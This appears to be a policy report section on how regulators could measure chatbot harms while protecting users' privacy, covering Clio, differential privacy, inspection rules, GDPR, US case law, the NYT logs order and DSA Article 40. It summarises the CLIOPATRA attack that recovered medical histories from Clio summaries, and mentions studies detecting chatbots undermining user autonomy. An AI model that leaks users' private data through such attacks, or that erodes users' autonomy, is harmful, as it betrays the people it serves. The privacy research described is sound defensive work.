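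| Incidents and near misses | Regular counts by type, and an account of each serious incident after the fix | Full reports after the fix | Incident files and agents' logs | Full reports as soon as they are due |
| AI use inside the laboratory | One headline measure that all companies calculate in the same way | The method, and a breakdown by broad type of work | Underlying tasks and ratings | The measure, its breakdown, and its effect on the speed of development |

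## Users' privacy and the risk of surveillance

Conversations show harm to users more clearly than any other record, and they are among the most private records a company holds. A 15-year-old who tells ChatGPT that she no longer wants to be alive may have told nobody else, and the same chat may name her school, her medication and a relative who hits her. To judge whether the chatbot answered her badly, a person or a program has to read what she wrote. A regulator can learn a lot without reading such conversations itself, but it can't check everything that way.

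### The surveillance objection

Critics of compulsory access can argue that a government would use data obtained for safety to help the police or to harm its political opponents. The fear is reasonable, because the software that measures harm can produce either a statistic or a list of people. Anthropic sorts conversations by topic with a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a statistic that identifies nobody.

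But when Anthropic looks for misuse, it switches off the rules that hide small groups, and authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Before the 2024 US election, the company searched conversations about politics in this way and removed some accounts, mostly for campaigning tasks that its terms forbid. A government with the same access could identify people writing for the opposition.

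Governments have repurposed confidential data before. During the Second World War, Congress suspended the confidentiality of the US census, and the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. In August 2025, the Internal Revenue Service gave the immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, and in November a federal judge found that the agency had probably broken the law.

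Pressure to search users' conversations can also come from people with good motives. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, ministers demanded that OpenAI explain why it had not told the police when it banned the attacker's account the year before. A regulator that held users' conversations would face the same demand after every attack, and would struggle to defend a rule that had stopped it from searching those conversations.

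The fear does harm by itself too. If people in crisis believe that officials read their chats, some will say less.

The risk of surveillance is a strong objection to a government archive of conversations but a weak one to a monthly failure rate, which identifies nobody and would not help police find a suspect. Police can already use a warrant to seek a suspect's chats from the company. The table lists ways to measure harm, roughly from least to most intrusive.

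| Method | Who reads the conversations | What a regulator can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals for large groups | Software at the company | How common a known event is | Readers can sometimes work out the hidden numbers |
| Automated summaries | A language model at the company | Patterns that nobody thought to count | Nobody can check the model's reading |
| Noise added to counts | Software at the company | The same totals, with a provable limit on what they reveal about one person | Small counts become useless |
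| Donated conversations | Researchers | How chats develop over months | Volunteers are not typical users |
| Supervised inspection of a raw sample | A few approved people | Whether the company's classifiers and graders are right | Strangers read private conversations |

### Totals and automated summaries

A minimum group size keeps a table from describing a handful of people. For OpenAI's usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) matched messages with users' jobs and education in a "clean room", a secure system that runs only approved queries. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

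Readers can sometimes calculate a hidden number from the published ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the table leaves that row out. Comparing two tables can also reveal a hidden number. If one reports 143 users in crisis in a town and another reports that 142 of them are under 80, then exactly one is 80 or older, even though both counts meet a minimum group size of 100.

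A minimum size also hides rare events, including the worst harms. In Anthropic's midterm analysis, requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or at most five in the whole sample. A minimum of 50 would remove them from the table. Detailed tables have the same problem even for a very large service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced public data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, or about 16,000 combinations, some of which must contain few people. A regulator could receive the small counts in confidence and publish them only after adding several months together.

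Totals cover only what someone chose to count, whereas Clio is meant to find patterns that nobody thought to look for. One language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model names and summarises each group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. An audit of its output from 5,000 real conversations found no groups with private data. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so any large developer could afford a monthly run.

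Researchers have used this kind of automation to study harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used classifiers to look for signs that the chatbot was undermining users' autonomy in almost 1.5 million Claude interactions from one week in December 2025, and no person read the raw text. The first filter kept 7.35% of the interactions for closer analysis, but this figure is not a rate of harm. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined classifiers with a survey and linked heavy users' answers to their use of the product. A company can study users' feelings this way and still release only totals.

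OpenAI's usage study took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed personal details, a model classified the messages, and no human saw them. The researchers left out

- people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages,
- users who said they were under 18,
- people who were not logged in, and
- deleted conversations and banned or deactivated accounts.

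These choices are considerate, but they make the study a poor guide for a regulator concerned with teenagers in crisis. Only 1.9% of messages in the study were about relationships and personal reflection. The share among 15-year-olds could be much higher, and people may well delete the conversations that embarrass or frighten them most. A regulator should probably insist on counting minors' conversations, because software can count them while exposing very little, and without them the regulator can't see the group that most needs protection.

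How well automated summaries protect users is disputed. For *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked their own copy of Anthropic's summary tool, Clio, which they had filled with invented medical chats. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers about protections it was exploring.

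Anthropic had also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users from summaries it was about to publish. They identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers attacks that interfere with the sample possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not rule out their attack, and that more people will have a motive to try it if more outsiders can see the results.

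The laboratory attack shows that Clio's protections can fail, but not that anyone has broken them in practice. A regulator could avoid most of this risk by never publishing written summaries, since a count of failures contains much less for an attacker to extract.

### Adding noise to counts

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published figure can reveal about one person. The publisher adds random noise to the figure, so that any result is almost as likely without that person's data as with it. A procedure M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

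Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so adding the girl's data to the dataset makes any result at most 10.5% more likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her data was included could be at most 52.5% sure of it after seeing the result.

One person can change a count of people by at most one, so the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. At an ε of 0.1, the scale is 10 and the noise is between −30 and +30 in 95% of draws.

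| True count | Range that contains the published count 95% of the time | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,170 to 1,230 | 2.5% |
| 12 | −18 to 42 | 250% |

Suppose 1,200 people had a crisis conversation in one month and 12 of them (1%) received a dangerous reply. The noise barely affects the 1,200, but the published number of dangerous replies could be 42, a rate of 3.5%, and there is a 15% chance that it would be below zero. That is too inaccurate for checking a limit of 2%. With 100 times as many people, the published rate would be between about 0.97% and 1.03%. The method therefore suits large services and long periods. A regulator checking a limit should receive the exact count and add noise only to what it publishes.

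Each person must also have a limited effect on the figure. If the table counts conversations and one user can have up to 20, the scale of the noise has to rise from 10 to 200. Repeated publication also weakens the protection. Twelve monthly tables, each with an ε of 0.1, have a combined ε of 1.2, so one person's presence could make a given set of results up to 3.3 times as likely.

Choosing ε is a political decision as well as a technical one. For the redistricting figures of the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau settled on a total of about 19.6 after users of the data complained that lower values distorted the counts. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply formal guarantees to Clio because it produces written descriptions and not just numbers. Annamalai and colleagues mention another system, URANIA, that provides formal guarantees.

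### When somebody has to read the conversations

A regulator can't check a company's classifier from the totals the classifier produces. To correct a crisis rate for false alarms, the regulator needs the classifier's error rates, which people measure by reading examples.

Between February and August 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only aggregated results. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The company discarded the results of one Oxford question for this reason. The appendix also warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, and the results will overstate the harm.

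Checking one model with another helps only in part. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with ratings from a Claude model. In one group, unrestricted role play with sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations. But the researchers treated Claude's ratings as the truth, so the comparison would not show any kind of hint that both models missed.

Volunteers can provide conversations for people to read. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with OpenAI's study, paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan shared their complete ChatGPT histories. A program removed names and contact details on each participant's device before the upload. The researchers acknowledge that no automatic method reliably removes all other identifying details, because people describe events in their lives, their workplaces and other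 people. The friends and relatives in those chats had not given consent. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tests a related risk by having a model predict users' demographics from their ChatGPT conversations.

Donated chats can show how a conversation changes over several months, which a random sample of single chats can't. But a teenager who is hiding a crisis from her parents is unlikely to donate hers, so donated chats can't be used to estimate how common such crises are.

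The remaining method is to let a few approved people read a random sample of real conversations. Stein and colleagues would not go this far, because they think monitoring usage directly requires either consent or privacy-preserving analysis. Nicholas also doubted that technical protections could ever justify giving researchers direct access to logs. Their concern applies most strongly to a standing right to browse, and much less to 1,000 conversations a month that clinicians read once to check a classifier. Company employees already read flagged conversations, so for users whose conversations are flagged, the question is whether an outsider may check the employees' work.

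Such a sample still exposes some users more than others. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations a week, the classifier flags about 59,000. If inspectors read 1,000 of these, each flagged conversation has a 1.7% chance of being read, about 170 times the average for all conversations. Most of the users whose conversations they read would be in distress.

A law could limit the intrusion with a few rules:

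- Inspectors take a random sample and cannot search by name, account or topic.
- The company removes names first, and inspectors work on its premises and take away only their grades.
- Nobody may use what inspectors read against a user, in court or anywhere else.
- The system records every conversation they open, and a separate privacy authority checks the record.

OpenAI already has some of the practical arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, lists protocols for four outside groups that assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The protocols include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

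The hardest case arises when an inspector reads that a user plans to kill someone. Forbidding the inspector to act would be indefensible, but requiring them to send the conversation to the police would turn the inspection into a search. The inspector could instead return the conversation to the company, which would treat it like any other flagged message. Inspectors would encounter fewer such emergencies if they sampled conversations that were a few weeks old.

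### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. A company can rely on a legal obligation to hand data to an authority, and the authority can rely on a public task that the law gives it. Conversations about suicide reveal information about health, and others reveal politics, religion or sex life. Article 9 gives such data extra protection, and a company can't use it on the basis of legitimate interest alone. It usually needs the user's explicit consent or a law with specific safeguards.

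In Europe, then, a statute can make sharing crisis conversations more lawful than a voluntary agreement would. The AI Act is a shaky basis for it, because its powers to request information were not written with users' conversations in mind. (The AI Office itself follows a separate regulation for EU institutions, with nearly the same rules.)

The GDPR also limits the purposes for which an organisation may use data. An authority that collects conversations to check a chatbot's safety may not simply pass them to the tax office. The rules are less strict for statistics, provided nobody uses them to make decisions about a particular person. A failure rate easily meets that condition.

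EU countries can make exceptions to this protection by passing laws that allow new uses of the data, including for criminal investigations, if the laws are necessary and proportionate. A statute on chatbot data would therefore have to rule out police use explicitly, and a later parliament could still change the statute.

Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. According to Anthropic's appendix, the EU's data protection authorities have proposed draft guidelines with three conditions for data to count as anonymous: no record singles out one person, the data cannot be matched with information held elsewhere, and it does not support a specific conclusion about an individual. A monthly failure rate for a large service should easily meet these conditions, but a chat log without names often would not.

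### What American law allows

The main American case on demands for business records about customers is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to keep registers of their guests and show them to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show the registers on demand by five votes to four, because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The case did not concern the duty to keep the registers.

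A law that let officials walk into OpenAI, read its logs and fine it on the spot for refusing would therefore probably be unconstitutional. The FTC's procedure should be constitutional because it gives a company time to object in court. The Supreme Court allows surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but it listed only four in *Patel* and would probably be slow to add AI.

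The right recognized in *Patel* belongs to the hotel, not its guests, so the decision would not help OpenAI's users if the company chose not to object to a demand. Under a doctrine from the 1970s, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception for a week or more of a phone's location records, which the police need a warrant to obtain. Chat logs can reveal more than location records, but users type their messages deliberately, while a phone reports its location automatically. The Court does not appear to have ruled on chatbot conversations.

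In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police. The hospital said it aimed to protect health, but the Supreme Court held that testing patients without their consent in order to involve the police violated the Fourth Amendment. A chatbot inspection that passed cases to prosecutors would invite the same challenge. The amendment can also apply when a private company searches because the government requires it, so hiring private verifiers would not necessarily avoid the problem.

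None of these cases stops a regulator from collecting totals. Congress could protect more detailed data by copying the law on federal statistics, which makes it a crime to use data collected under a promise of confidentiality for other purposes. But Congress can also suspend such a promise, as the transfer of census data during World War II shows.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

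The largest known demand for chatbot conversations came in a private lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and later wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI called this a threat to privacy, and some users tried to intervene in the case but failed. The duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

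OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million conversations, but it later objected to handing over all of them and proposed to search for the relevant ones itself, arguing that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with names and other identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. The judges thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users adequately. Stein also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the government has secretly recorded.

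A newspaper's lawyers thus won access to 20 million chats, 20,000 times as many as the 1,000 that a clinician would read in the example above. That weakens any claim by the company that a small, supervised inspection would be an unprecedented intrusion. But users had no say in the lawyers' access, and removing names from the chats can't remove every story that identifies someone.

The preservation order shows the risk of requiring companies to keep logs for auditors. A duty to retain everything would override every user's choice to delete. The law could instead require a company to set aside a small random sample each week, without names, and keep it for a fixed period while deleting the rest as usual. In the example of 10 million conversations, a sample of one in 1,000 would contain 10,000 conversations but probably only about ten crises, so the company would have to set aside a larger share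 of flagged conversations.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It has three tiers of access.

| Tier | Who gets access | Which data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | The European Commission and the national coordinator where the platform is based | Whatever they need to check compliance, including explanations of algorithms | A reasoned request, and use only for checking compliance |
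| Vetted researchers | Researchers whom the national coordinator approves | Non-public data | Research on systemic risks in the EU, with protection for personal data |
| Other qualifying researchers | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Data that is already public on the platform | Similar conditions, but no approval from the coordinator |

Regulators may use the data only to check compliance, which answers part of the surveillance objection. The national coordinator, rather than the platform, decides which researchers qualify. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined voluntary AI programmes in which companies made that choice and could favour research that was less commercially threatening. Anthropic's pilot is more generous than those programmes because its partners may publish findings that embarrass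 the company. But Anthropic picked groups it already knew, and it could end the programme at any time.

The middle tier could not start until the Commission's detailed rules, adopted in July 2025, took effect on October 29, 2025. Platforms must publish an overview of the data that researchers can request. Researchers apply through a common portal, and the coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The request specifies how the researchers will get the data, for instance in a secure environment that prevents copying. If the coordinator rejects a platform's objections, the platform can ask for mediation.

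On December 5, 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, penalizing X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier, and X has challenged the fine in court. In October 2025 the Commission had also reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

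All three cases concern the bottom tier, where the data is already public and the risk to privacy is lowest. Under the 2025 rules, coordinators could take until late February 2026 to decide even the first applications for non-public data, and no prominent study based on such data seems to have appeared yet. The system has shown that a regulator can punish a platform for shutting researchers out, but not yet that vetted researchers can study non-public data at scale without harming users.

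Article 40 may already apply to some chatbots. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that it could cover the chatbots that Microsoft, Google and Meta build into their largest platforms. Two European research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have asked Microsoft for data on the use of its Copilot. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold. If the Commission treats ChatGPT as a very large search engine, there will be a dispute over whether the duty covers only searches or every conversation.

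A version of Article 40 for chatbots would need one major change, a requirement that companies publish statistics in place of the public data in the bottom tier. Researchers can often study social media posts without the platform's help because the posts are public. Almost all chatbot conversations are private, so the bottom tier would otherwise be empty.
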